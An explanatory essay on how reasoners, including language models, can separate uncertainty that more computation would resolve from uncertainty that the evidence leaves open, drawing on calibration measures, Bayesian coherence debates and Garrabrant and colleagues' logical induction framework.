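# Can AI systems tell compute-limited ignorance from uncertainty about the world?

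## Two reasons for being unsure

A reasoner can be unsure of an answer because its evidence is incomplete, or because it has not finished working out what the evidence implies. The difference matters for language models because developers and users can now choose how much computation a model uses on a question. Extra computation can resolve only the second kind of uncertainty, since it cannot supply missing facts.

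A sensible person would give a credence, or degree of belief between 0 and 1, of 0.5 both to the 400-trillionth decimal digit of pi being odd and to a fair coin landing heads tomorrow. The digit is uncertain because computers haven't reached it yet. According to Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026), the technology companies StorageReview and Micron reached a record 314 trillion digits after nearly 110 days of constant computation on one server. The definition of pi already fixes the digits beyond that point, so a longer run would turn the 0.5 into 0 or 1. More computation wouldn't settle the coin toss, because the facts available today leave the result open.

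In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) illustrate both kinds of uncertainty with one example. An observer knows a computer's program but not its output. The observer may be unsure because the input came from a coin toss they did not see, or because the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even and they have not done the calculation. They could settle the question about the digit by thinking alone, but not the one about the coin toss. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from one's own beliefs, including the output of a program one has not run. Garrabrant and colleagues trace the problem back at least to Good's work in 1950.

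### Credence at a compute budget

A reasoner's credence in a claim, c(t, E), depends on the evidence E and the amount of computation t, which might be measured in seconds, arithmetic operations or words of written reasoning. If c(t, E) eventually reaches 0 or 1 and stays there as t grows with E fixed, the evidence settled the claim all along, and the earlier doubt was *compute-limited ignorance*. If c(t, E) levels off somewhere in between, the claim is *underdetermined*, meaning the evidence leaves it open however long one reasons. Both definitions assume that the reasoner computes competently. A person who keeps repeating the same steps will stay at 0.5 forever on a claim about a digit of pi, even though competent computation would settle it.

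Testing whether a number is prime shows c(t, E) moving in small steps. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, notes that before any divisibility tests, a reasonable credence that a large number N is prime is about 1/ln N, or roughly 1 in 690 for a 300-digit number. *What's the deal with logical uncertainty*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes the randomised tests that cryptographers use. A prime passes every test, while a composite number passes each with probability at most one quarter. Five passes therefore raise the credence from 0.0014 to at least about 0.6, and ten raise it above 0.999. The reasoner receives no new information about N from outside, and the test's random choices provide none either.

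The evidence can settle a question that a given compute budget is too small to answer. Yuan's example is the digit of pi at position 10^100, which nobody, as far as Yuan knows, has the resources to compute in a reasonable time. Bloom and Demski point out in *Logical Uncertainty* that a finite amount of computing would still replace that doubt with certainty. The digit is therefore a case of compute-limited ignorance, though in practice a reasoner can do no more about it than about the coin. This is why a useful statement about what thinking will achieve has to specify how much thinking.

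The LessWrong discussion opens with the objection that the two kinds of uncertainty differ only in which resource the reasoner lacks. A device for seeing through an opaque box would settle a coin toss inside it, just as a large enough computer would settle a digit of pi. That seems right as far as it goes, and the definitions above are also relative to resources. But a reasoner still has to know which resource it needs, since the viewing device would not help with pi, nor the computer with the coin. Some of the replies add a theoretical difference, which is that one can describe a consistent world in which the coin fell the other way, but not one in which pi has another digit. This causes trouble for standard probability theory, which assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner already knows every consequence of its beliefs.

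Most real questions mix the two kinds of ignorance. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) write that most practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty, in an abstract reproduced in MIRI's *New report* (2015). In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) invent an exception, a video-game player named Alexei who can hold an entire game in his mind. Alexei may not know which game he is playing, but he always knows what a particular game will do when he presses a button.

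A poker player's situation is different from Alexei's. In Texas hold'em, once all five shared cards are face up, a player can see seven cards, and her opponent holds one of the 990 possible pairs from the other 45. At a glance, her credence that she has the better hand might be 0.5. Suppose she then goes through the pairs and finds that she beats 693 of them. Ignoring ties and any information from the opponent's betting, her credence should now be 0.7. Her evidence has not changed, so the increase came from computation alone. More counting won't change her credence further, and she can reach 0 or 1 only by seeing her opponent's cards.

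### Why accuracy scores miss the difference

For a language model, t is *test-time compute*, the computation the model uses while answering rather than during training. A thinking budget is a cap on t. Developers already vary t in experiments. For example, after one of its models disproved a conjecture in discrete geometry, OpenAI measured how often its models succeeded on the same problem with different amounts of test-time compute.

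The usual ways of grading stated probabilities don't include t. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the statements turn out true. Garrabrant and colleagues remark that a reasoner is not very reliable if the things it puts at 30% happen 80% of the time. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25.

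Suppose a reasoner gives 50% credence to each of a hundred claims that a coin will land heads, and to each of a hundred claims that an uncomputed digit of pi is even. About half the claims in each group will be true, so the reasoner is well calibrated on both. Its Brier score is also 0.25 on both, so neither measure distinguishes the two groups. If it then computes the digits, its score on them falls to 0, while its score on the coins stays at 0.25. A reasoner that can tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart should be able to predict, at least in part, how its credences will respond to more computation.

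### The spread of later credence

Let p be a reasoner's credence now and Q its credence after further computation. The *martingale property* requires the expected value of Q to equal p, because a reasoner that is at 0.5 but expects to average 0.6 after another hour of thought already has grounds for moving to 0.6. Real reasoners may violate the property, though Garrabrant and colleagues proved that one algorithm comes to satisfy a version of it in the long run. Where the property holds, the expected change in credence is zero for both the digit and the coin.

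The expected size of the change is another matter. Call the variance of Q, as the reasoner now sees it, the *spread of later credence*. If the computation is certain to settle the claim, Q will be 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so the variance is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

If the computation is irrelevant to the claim, Q equals p and the variance is 0. If it settles the claim with probability r and otherwise leaves the credence unchanged, the variance is r × p(1 − p).

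At p = 0.5, certain resolution gives a variance of 0.25 and no resolution gives 0. A 60% chance of resolution gives 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, which is 60% of the maximum. The maximum is p(1 − p), which shrinks as p moves away from 0.5. For example, it is only 0.09 for a credence of 0.1 that a distant digit of pi is a 7. Comparisons between questions should therefore use the variance as a share of p(1 − p) rather than the raw variance.

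This is an elementary derivation, not a published test. The share equals the chance of resolution only if a failed attempt leaves the credence unchanged, and often it doesn't. For example, a reasoner might hold a conjecture at 0.5 and run a computer search that would find a counterexample 60% of the time if the conjecture were false. With probability 0.3 the search succeeds and the credence drops to 0. With probability 0.7 it finds nothing and the credence rises to 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. The average is still 0.5, as the martingale property requires, but the spread is about 0.107, or 43% of the maximum. In general, the share is the fraction of the present uncertainty that the reasoner expects to lose. The spread is also the expected improvement in the Brier score. A calibrated reasoner at 0.5 with a spread of 0.15 expects its score to fall from 0.25 to 0.10.

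A stated spread is a forecast that one can check, though a single question would show very little. If a reasoner assigns a credence of 0.5 and a spread of 0.15 to each of a hundred questions, the squared changes in its credence after the extra computation should average about 0.15.

Someone who updates by Bayes' rule must on average grow more certain as information arrives. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the person's credence, and show that the expected sum of squared changes in credence must equal the expected fall in uncertainty. Their example is a person waiting to see whether two fair coins both land heads. The credence starts at 1/4, so the uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the credence falls to 0, a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, the credence rises to 1/2 and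 then goes to 0 or 1, a total movement of 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty. In data on nearly 300 geopolitical events, Augenblick and Rabin found that human forecasters' beliefs moved about 20% more than this equality allows. These results concern new information from outside, and applying them to computation requires the further assumption that unfinished reasoning also obeys the martingale property.

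With that assumption, the same arithmetic divides the uncertainty in a mixed question between computation and evidence. Suppose the poker player, before counting, thought it equally likely that the count would put her chance of winning at 0.7 or 0.3. The count then has a spread of 0.2², or 0.04. Whichever figure she gets, seeing the opponent's cards then has a spread of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. These add up to 0.25, so computation accounts for 16% of her uncertainty and evidence for 84%. The split depends on the order, because a player who has not yet worked out which hands beat which learns nothing about the winner from seeing the cards.

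### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine learning commonly distinguishes *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from chance in the data, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, illustrates the aleatoric kind with a fair coin, for which no additional context or training data would allow a better prediction than 50%. Epistemic uncertainty can be reduced, and the survey's ways of reducing it are better training examples and examples in the prompt, which are both forms of data rather than additional computation.

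The digit of pi fits neither kind of uncertainty well, because it isn't random and the reasoner doesn't lack data. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) presents a common formula in which the total uncertainty of a prediction, measured as entropy, is the sum of two terms. The aleatoric term is the entropy that remains once one knows the model's parameters, the numbers it acquired in training. The epistemic term is the entropy that knowing the parameters would remove. Suppose that every plausible setting of the parameters yields a model that assigns 50% to the digit of pi when it has a second to answer. Knowing the parameters would then remove no entropy, so the whole bit would count as aleatoric, as it does for the coin, even though the same models might all find the digit if they ran for long enough. The formula doesn't include t, so it can't distinguish the two cases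 unless someone adds a term for computation, as some statistical methods do.

Other definitions give different answers. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, review the competing schools and consider a learner who has narrowed the possibilities to two, a certain yes or a certain no. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum for researchers who define it as disagreement among the remaining models, but close to its minimum for those who define it by how many models remain. The same applies to a digit that is either certainly odd or certainly even. Kirchhof and colleagues also describe a dispute about models that are too simple for their data, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. One school counts the remaining error as irreducible because no amount of data would remove it within that class of models, although a richer model would. A tight limit on computation raises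 much the same difficulty.

The terms remain useful for separating noise from a shortage of training data. They do not say whether another hour of thinking would help.

### What confusion costs

A reasoner that treats an underdetermined question as one it hasn't finished working out will keep thinking to no purpose. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, call the general fault "control mismatch", meaning a remedy aimed at the wrong component of the error or uncertainty. For instance, drawing more samples from a model may average out random variation without correcting a mistake that all the samples share. They offer this as a diagnostic hypothesis, and it is plausible.

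A model that treats every question as solvable can waste computation. It may also make up an answer, which is probably worse and is what Kirchhof and colleagues mean by hallucination. Longer reasoning does not supply essential information that a user has left out. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the model should ask for it, look for further information, or explain what is missing.

The opposite mistake is to give up on a question that more work would settle. Abstention, meaning declining to answer or saying that the information is insufficient, is right when the question is how a coin will land tomorrow, but not when it is a sum. Recent work in mathematics shows how many open questions more computation can settle. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, describe how OpenAI released results in October 2026 on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had put to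 a model. By OpenAI's count, the model solved 63% of the 372 in full and special cases of another 27%, using an average of about three hours of ordinary computation per result and no new experiments or observations. Complete computer-checkable proofs accompany 42% of the results, and OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days. For the other 3,600 or so problems, three hours without a result is weak evidence about whether thirty would produce one. At least one of the major results in the release, a theorem about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours.

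## Why standard probability theory has no room for unfinished reasoning

Under the standard rules of probability, a credence of 0.5 that the 400-trillionth digit of pi is odd is a mistake. The credence has to be 0 or 1, whichever is right, even though nobody has computed the digit. The same goes for every question that a finite calculation would answer.

### How theorems get probability 1

Three rules of standard probability theory are enough to show that it has no room for unfinished reasoning. Credences lie between 0 and 1. A claim that is true in every possible world gets credence 1. If two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their credences.

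Exactly one of a claim A and its denial is true, so P(A) + P(not-A) = 1. If A implies B, then A and not-B cannot both be true, so P(A) + P(not-B) is the credence in "A or not-B", which is at most 1. Replacing P(not-B) with 1 − P(B) gives P(A) ≤ P(B), so credence in a claim can never exceed credence in anything it implies. Two claims that imply each other must therefore have equal credence, however long the proof that connects them.

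In logic, every claim implies any claim that could not have been false. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) applies this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the digit is a 7, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies that it is, so a reasoner who follows the rules of probability must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If it is some other digit, the same argument applies to the denial, so the credence in a 7 must be 0. Before doing the calculation, most people would choose a credence of 0.1, which breaks the rules in either case.

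Credences that obey the rules are *coherent*. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) defines coherence relative to a mathematical theory such as Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. A coherent reasoner gives probability 1 to every theorem. If the theory proves that two claims are incompatible, the reasoner's probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. Peano arithmetic can prove what any program that finishes will output, because a record of the program's steps amounts to a proof. A coherent reasoner is therefore certain of the output of every such program without running it. No algorithm can compute a full set of coherent credences. Intermediate credences remain possible for mathematical claims that the theory neither proves nor refutes, but further deduction from the same axioms would not settle those claims,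 so they are underdetermined rather than cases of compute-limited ignorance.

For a coherent reasoner, then, c(t, E) does not depend on t. The poker player in the previous section would have a credence of 0.7 as soon as she saw her seven cards, and the spread from going through the 990 pairs would be zero. All her uncertainty would be about her opponent's cards.

### The betting argument and the price of computation

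The best-known argument for coherence treats credences as betting prices. A reasoner with a credence of 0.6 in rain should be willing to pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains. If the reasoner also has a credence of 0.6 in no rain, it will pay 60p for the opposite ticket and lose 20p overall, whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (Garber, 1983) defines credences as coherent if they allow no series of bets that would lose in every possible state of the world.

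A credence of 0.1 that the digit is a 7 fails this test. If the digit is a 7, the reasoner will accept 10p for a ticket that is certain to cost it £1. If it isn't, the reasoner will pay 10p for a worthless ticket. Pi has the same digits in every possible world, so the loss counts as certain.

A bookmaker has to know the digit to arrange that loss. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with observing that a bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks, so anyone who isn't logically omniscient can be exploited. A bookmaker who had already seen a coin land could take the reasoner's money just as reliably, but nobody concludes that a credence of 0.5 in heads was irrational, because the reasoner would have won in another possible world. The argument treats the two bets differently only because it counts worlds where the coin landed the other way as possible,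 but not worlds where the digit is different. The reasoner could protect itself by computing the digit, and the argument assumes that this takes no time or other resources.

Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of personal probability, objected to this in 1967. He pointed out that someone who had to bet on a remote digit of pi would need to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, and suspected that this would lead to paradox but could not prove it. His example is a case of compute-limited ignorance, since a calculation would resolve it, but he gave no rule for what the person's credence should be before doing the calculation.

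Garber thinks it is absurd that the theory treats logical and empirical ignorance differently. He writes that not knowing the smallest prime above one million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. The prime is 1,000,003, which a person could work out by hand in an afternoon. He seems right that not knowing the prime deserves no more blame, though finding it takes computation rather than evidence about the world.

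### Letting the person's knowledge decide what is possible

Ian Hacking answered Savage in the same year, in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. He proposed counting something as possible for a person unless the person knows it to be false. Someone can know one claim and know that it implies another, yet not know the second because they have never drawn the inference. On this approach, someone who has not computed the digit is no longer at fault for giving 7 a credence of 0.1, since each of the ten digits is still possible for them.

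Hacking's account explains why the unlucky bettor is not irrational, but it doesn't distinguish between kinds of ignorance. It defines a claim as possible for a person when they don't know it to be false, whether the claim is about a digit they haven't computed or a coin they haven't seen. One could separately record why each possibility remains open, but the probabilities themselves don't include that information.

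Garber also objects that tying coherence to what a person knows preserves little of the mathematical structure that made probability theory useful, and that it brings the disputed notion of knowledge into a theory that had needed only degrees of belief.

### Probabilities that change with thought

The statistician I. J. Good accepted that probabilities can change without new evidence. He called such probabilities "evolving" and later "dynamic". Chess, one of his subjects, illustrates this. The rules and the position already determine whether White can force a win, but a player's probability of a win for White rises and falls as the player analyzes the position.

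Good never set the idea out systematically, so Garber states a version for him. When a reasoner discovers that a hypothesis h entails a piece of evidence e, it must set the probability of e given h to 1, and then make its other credences as coherent as it can. Garber objects that this rule does not determine whether the discovery counts for or against h. Suppose a reasoner has credence 0.4 in h and 0.3 in "h and e", and then discovers the entailment. The two credences must now be equal, but the reasoner can lower the first to 0.3, raise the second to 0.4, or raise both to 0.5.

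Garber also dislikes having one rule for learning from proofs and another for learning from observation. Yet having two rules is arguably the most useful feature of Good's approach for telling the two kinds of ignorance apart, because the reasoner has a record of which rule last changed its credence. That record covers only past changes, though. In Garber's version, the reasoner has no credence about what an unfinished proof will show, so it has no basis for forecasting the effect of more thinking.

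### Garber's credence in an entailment

Garber's proposal does include such a credence. He developed it to solve a puzzle that Clark Glymour raised in 1980. Einstein argued for general relativity in 1915 by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. In standard probability theory, evidence e that already has probability 1 can't raise the probability of any hypothesis h, because P(h given e) then equals P(h). Yet the anomaly plainly raised Einstein's confidence in general relativity.

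Garber argues that Einstein learned from the calculation how his theory was connected to long-known evidence about Mercury. A logically omniscient physicist would have seen that connection as soon as the theory was formulated. If Garber is right, computation alone sometimes changes credence in a claim about the world in ordinary science, and a theory of evidence that leaves out computation will get those cases wrong.

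To make room for this, Garber gives up the idea of one ideal language in which a reasoner can express everything. He instead treats probability theory as a "hand-held calculator" into which a scientist enters only the sentences that matter to the problem. One of these may be "h entails e", which the calculator handles as a single unit with no internal structure. The possible states of the world are then all the ways of assigning true and false to the units. Since the entailment is false in some of those states, a coherent reasoner may give it any credence. Garber adds the condition that anyone certain of both h and the entailment must also be certain of e. He proves that nearly every entailment can still have a credence strictly between 0 and 1.

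He then works through a numerical example. The reasoner is certain of e and has a credence of 0.4 in h and of 0.4 that h entails e. The four combinations have these probabilities:

| | h entails e | h does not entail e |
|---|---|---|
| h is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| h is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

If the reasoner finds that the entailment holds, its credence in h rises from 0.4 to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. If it finds that the entailment fails, its credence falls to 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. The average of the two credences, weighted by the probability of each finding, is 0.4, as the martingale property requires. The spread is about 0.082, or 34% of the maximum of 0.24. The reasoner is already certain of the evidence, so all of this spread comes from working out a logical relation.

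Garber's reasoner can be unsure of theorems, and it can also calculate in advance how far settling one specific logical question would move its belief about the world. But someone still has to tell it that the question is a logical one. Its calculations treat "h entails e" exactly as they would treat "it will rain", because Garber leaves the interpretation that makes the sentence a claim about logic outside the system. He notes that his extra condition would hold even if "h entails e" were read as "h and e", which is not an entailment. The example also assumes that the reasoner will finish the derivation. With limited compute, it would need a further credence that the derivation will succeed in time.

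The reasoner must still recognise every tautology in its own small language. With 300 basic sentences, a full truth table has 2^300 rows, or about 2 × 10^90. Further conditions could make "entails" behave more like entailment, but Garber acknowledges that each one takes away some freedom and brings the reasoner closer to omniscience.

Garber's solution to the puzzle about Mercury remains controversial. The theorem shows that discovering an entailment *can* raise confidence in a hypothesis, but it does so only if the reasoner thinks the entailment is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Garber could find no illuminating general account of when that is reasonable. Glymour agreed that discovering the connection was what mattered, but thought that degrees of belief had little to do with it. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that both Garber's solution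 and later ones of the same type have serious internal difficulties, and that the approach cannot solve the problem in any form. These objections concern how science confirms theories, and they don't affect the narrower point that a coherent reasoner can have an intermediate credence in an entailment if it treats the entailment as a unit.

### Gaifman's limited reasoner

In 1964, Haim Gaifman worked out much of the mathematics of coherent credences over logical sentences. Forty years later, his paper *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* dealt with reasoners who lack the resources to be fully coherent. Such a reasoner assigns probabilities to a limited set of sentences, and those probabilities have to respect only the logical relations it can deduce with its limited means. They may have to change when the reasoner considers more sentences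 or carries its deductions further.

Of these proposals, Gaifman's comes closest to including t in the credence, because it assigns probabilities to a reasoner with particular resources. One could compare the reasoner's probabilities at two levels of resources, with its evidence fixed, and attribute any difference to computation. But a reasoner at the lower level doesn't have the higher-level probabilities, so it would need to estimate them. Gaifman's proposal allows intermediate probabilities at each level but doesn't provide that estimate.

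### What a bounded reasoner should aim at

Garber warns that if coherence is relaxed into a distant goal, the theorems of probability apply to a reasoner at the end of inquiry and imply little of interest about what it should believe now. With no condition at all on present beliefs, the theory would be no more than an idealised psychology. It would allow a person to give a theorem a credence of 0.1, or 0.9, or one that changes with the day of the week.

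Declan Smithies defends the ideal of logical omniscience in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience* (2015). He argues that perfect rationality requires certainty in every logical truth, and that human inability to achieve this is no objection, because an ideal can be out of reach. On his account, logical facts themselves justify belief in a logical truth, and reasoning only enables a person to form the belief. The ideal provides another way to define compute-limited ignorance, as the gap between a person's credence and that of a logically omniscient reasoner with the same evidence, but measuring that gap for a particular digit of pi requires computing the digit.

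Julia Staffel, in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), argues that people who cannot be coherent can still benefit from being closer to it, through smaller guaranteed betting losses and greater accuracy. This is a reply to the worry that any credences are as good as any others once coherence is out of reach, but much depends on how one measures closeness. For the ten claims that a distant digit of pi is 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the only coherent credences are 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. A cautious reasoner who gives each claim 0.1 is off by 0.9 on one claim and by 0.1 on each of the other nine, a total of 1.8. A reckless reasoner who picks a digit at random and becomes certain of it is off by a total of 2 nine times out of ten and by 0 otherwise, which also averages 1.8. If one squares the errors, as the Brier score does, the cautious reasoner's total is 0.9 and the reckless one's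 average is still 1.8, so only the squared measure favours the cautious reasoner.

Another reply sets conditions on how credences develop over time. Requiring them to become coherent eventually is too weak, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out in *Inductive Coherence*. An algorithm could give a theorem any probability until it found a proof, then switch to 1, and still be coherent in the limit. Requiring certainty about every theorem with a proof below some length is also too weak, since the algorithm's credences in theorems with longer proofs could still be arbitrary.

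Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues propose that an algorithm should learn to use patterns before it can prove the individual cases. Suppose a program, given a number n, outputs 0, outputs 1 or runs forever. It can't output both 0 and 1, so a good reasoner's credences in those two outcomes should add up to no more than 1, even when n is too large for the program to be run. Inductive coherence extends this to any sequence of claims that a program can list quickly. If exactly one of three claims is provably true at every step, the total credence in the three must approach 1 as the sequence goes on, even if the proofs grow too long to find. They prove that an algorithm with this property is also coherent in the limit.

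Inductive coherence rules out arbitrary credences in the long run. The later logical induction criterion rules out more, by requiring that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits from a reasoner. But inductive coherence sets no deadline for learning a given pattern, so at any particular moment an inductively coherent algorithm could still have a poor credence in any particular theorem. The time needed for a single round of its calculations may also grow exponentially or worse.

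## Logical induction and the limits of any general test

A reasoner that must price every mathematical claim and trade at that price will lose money if its prices ignore a pattern that a trader can find. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues use this idea to define a standard for credences that change with computation. The standard comes close to a test for compute-limited ignorance, because the credences converge to 0 or 1 for exactly the sentences that the axioms prove or disprove. But no program can compute in general how long this will take, and the same obstacle rules out every other general test.

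### Sentences as shares

The reasoner has more computing time each day. On day n it gives each sentence a credence, which is also the price at which it must buy or sell shares in that sentence. A share pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. In the notation used so far, t is the day, and the evidence E is a fixed set of axioms, such as those of Peano arithmetic.

Meanwhile, a slow process publishes theorems. By day n, it might have published every theorem with a Peano arithmetic proof of at most n characters. The reasoner can read this list but is meant to set reasonable prices well before the proofs appear.

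The traders are programs that read the prices and place orders. A trader is *efficiently computable* if the time it takes to compute its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. To value a trader's holdings, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every assignment of true and false that is consistent with the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all these assignments, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. A reasoner whose prices no efficiently computable trader can exploit is a *logical inductor*.

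Suppose a reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader never has more than $5 at risk. After 1,000 days it has paid $500 for shares worth $1,000, and its profit keeps growing, so this reasoner isn't a logical inductor.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but prove neither A nor B, and the prices are 20 cents for A and 30 cents for B. Ten shares of each cost $5. Once "A or B" is proved, at least one of the two sentences must be true, so the shares are worth at least $10 together. The criterion therefore constrains credences in underdetermined claims as well as settled ones.

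This is a weaker demand than the one in the previous section's Dutch book argument, because the bookmaker can use only logical facts it can find with limited computing time, rather than any logical fact.

### How a market maker satisfies the criterion

The prices have to allow for the traders' orders, and the orders depend on the prices, so there may be no workable price. For example, a trader could buy the sentence "On day n, the price of this sentence is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sell it otherwise. That trader wants to trade at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring orders to vary continuously with prices, so that between a price at which a trader buys and a price at which it sells, there is one at which it does neither.

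For example, suppose one trader buys 0.7 − p shares of a sentence at price p, and another buys 2(0.4 − p), where a negative number means selling. At a price of 0.5, the first buys 0.2 of a share and the second sells 0.2, so together they trade nothing. With many traders and many sentences, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there are prices at which the combined order buys only sentences priced at $1 and sells only sentences priced at $0, so it cannot make money whichever sentences are true. The market maker searches for prices close enough to these that the combined order gains at most 2^−n dollars on day n. Over all days, the combined orders therefore gain less than $1 in total.

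The algorithm still has to handle infinitely many traders. It goes through a list of them, adding one to the mixture each day. Each trader has a fixed budget, and those further down the list get less weight. The traders' possible losses therefore add up to a finite sum, so if one trader could exploit the prices, the mixture would too. But the market maker limits the mixture's gain to $1, so no trader on the list can exploit the prices.

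### Credence ahead of proof

A reasoner that waits for a proof of each theorem before switching its credence to 1 is eventually right, but unlike a logical inductor, it learns nothing from the proofs it has already found. Suppose a program takes a number n and always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no proof covers all values of n at once. Running the program proves the claim for a single n, but the running time grows enormously with n. The first proof might take a day, the second ten days and the third a hundred. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor's credence on day n that the output for n is 0, 1 or 2 still approaches 1 as n grows. The same holds for any list of theorems that a program can write out efficiently, however long their proofs.

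If the price of the nth claim kept dropping below 0.95, a trader could buy a share at that price, wait for the proof, make at least 5 cents, and then reinvest the money in the same way. It would never risk more than $1, and its profits would grow without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

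So a reasoner can become less ignorant about the result of a calculation without doing that calculation, if it has enough finished calculations of the same type. The theorem doesn't specify how many are enough.

### Digits, coins and the first digit of a huge number

When there is no pattern to find, a good credence in a claim is the fraction of similar claims that are true. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues based a test on this idea in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015), using a sequence of rapidly growing numbers. The first is 3³, or 27. The second is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of that many 3s, each the exponent of the one below, and nobody is ever likely to know its first digit.

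All of these numbers are powers of 3. The proportion of powers of 3 whose first digit is 1 is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30103, as Benford's law predicts. A method passes the Benford test if its credence that the nth number begins with a 1 approaches 0.30103 while its running time stays within a set limit. Programming in the answer would defeat the purpose of the test, so the general version covers every list of sentences whose truth values no quick method can tell from flips of a biased coin. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues give an algorithm that passes. It looks for a class of sentences that contains the one in question and has no subclass that a short program can pick out and that has a noticeably different frequency of truth. They assume, without proof, that the first digits of the huge numbers are patternless in this sense.

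They left open whether a method could pass this test and also settle on a stable credence for sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute. A logical inductor has versions of both properties. Its credence in a sentence is the price at which traders can buy or sell it, and this price converges because otherwise a trader could buy low and sell high forever. And if no efficient method can predict certain remote digits of pi, its credence that such a digit is a 7 approaches 0.1 long before it can compute the digit.

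Garrabrant and colleagues also point out that a list of sentences whose truth values actually came from a weighted coin would almost certainly count as patternless. The credence is therefore the same for an uncomputed digit as for a coin with the same odds. The two credences have to match if no efficient method can distinguish the digit from the coin, and cryptographers build pseudorandom generators so that no efficient method can distinguish their output from coin flips.

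### What an inductor expects of its later credence

A logical inductor can also have credences about its own future credences, because a program computes them. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any efficiently listed family of sentences, the gap between the inductor's current credence in a sentence and the credence it expects to have on a chosen later day shrinks towards zero. This is the martingale property for computation, which researchers have since tested in language models. An inductor may violate this property at first, but it cannot keep expecting its credences to rise.

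A related theorem shows that a logical inductor comes to treat its later credences as better informed than its present ones. It may assign a sentence a low probability today, but conditional on its later credence in that sentence being above 0.95, it comes to assign the sentence a probability of at least about 0.95. The exact statement uses a gradual threshold because of sentences such as "My later credence in this sentence will be below 0.5", where deferring to the later credence would be a mistake.

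A result about the spread of later credence follows in a few lines from the named theorems, though none of them is about spread. Let p be the inductor's credence today that a remote digit is a 7, and let Q be its credence on a day late enough for it to compute the digit easily. By then Q is close to 0 or 1, so Q² is close to Q. The inductor learns this, so its expected value for Q² approaches its expected value for Q, which is p by the martingale property. The spread is the expected value of Q² minus p², so it approaches p − p². This equals p(1 − p), the maximum spread for a given p.

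In a second family of sentences, prices hardly move between the two days. The squared change in price is then close to zero, and because a program can compute it, the inductor's expected value for it approaches zero too. The inductor's forecasts would therefore come to distinguish the two families, even if it gave every sentence in both a credence of 0.1. But an underdetermined sentence need not belong to a family of this second type. Its price can move a good deal as the inductor learns how it relates to other sentences, and only later settle at an intermediate value.

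### Where the prices end up

A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute is *independent* of them. The final price of an independent sentence lies strictly between 0 and 1, a property that Garrabrant and colleagues call non-dogmatism. To see why, suppose the price of such a sentence fell towards 0. A trader with $1 could spend 50 cents on one share when the price fell below 1/2, 25 cents on another when it fell below 1/4, and so on. It would collect an unlimited number of shares without ever spending more than its dollar. Since the axioms never refute the sentence, there would always be an assignment in which every share paid out, so the trader would exploit the market. If the price approached 1 instead, a trader could exploit the market in the same way by selling shares.

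A logical inductor's probabilities converge to 1 for theorems, to 0 for refutable sentences, and to values strictly in between for underdetermined ones. The limits therefore separate settled sentences from underdetermined ones perfectly. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the statement of its consistency is underdetermined. An inductor becomes nearly certain that no contradiction will turn up in proofs of any length it can specify, but its probability that no proof of any length contains one stays below 1.

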